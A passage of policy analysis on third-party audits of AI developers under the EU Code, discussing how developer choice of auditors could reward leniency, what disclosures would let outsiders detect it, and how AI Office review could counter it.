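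A single disagreement between auditors would be weak evidence that one of them was lenient. It would be more worrying if one auditor regularly used fewer attempts, weaker tools or less access, and also won more business. Outsiders could detect such a pattern only if developers disclosed the settings of each audit and which auditors they had approached before choosing one.

The EU partly meets the conditions for the first prediction, because the Code leaves much unspecified and developers choose their evaluators. The AI Office could provide the missing review by examining some audits closely and publicly explaining any rejections. If it accepts nearly every audit without comment, developers will soon learn how little they need to do.

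The clearest evidence against the view that incentives and oversight matter more than wording would come from auditors whom the developers had not chosen and whose work a competent regulator regularly reviewed. If those auditors still spent less effort each year under open criteria, while similar auditors with prescribed tests did not, the original claim about goals would look much stronger.
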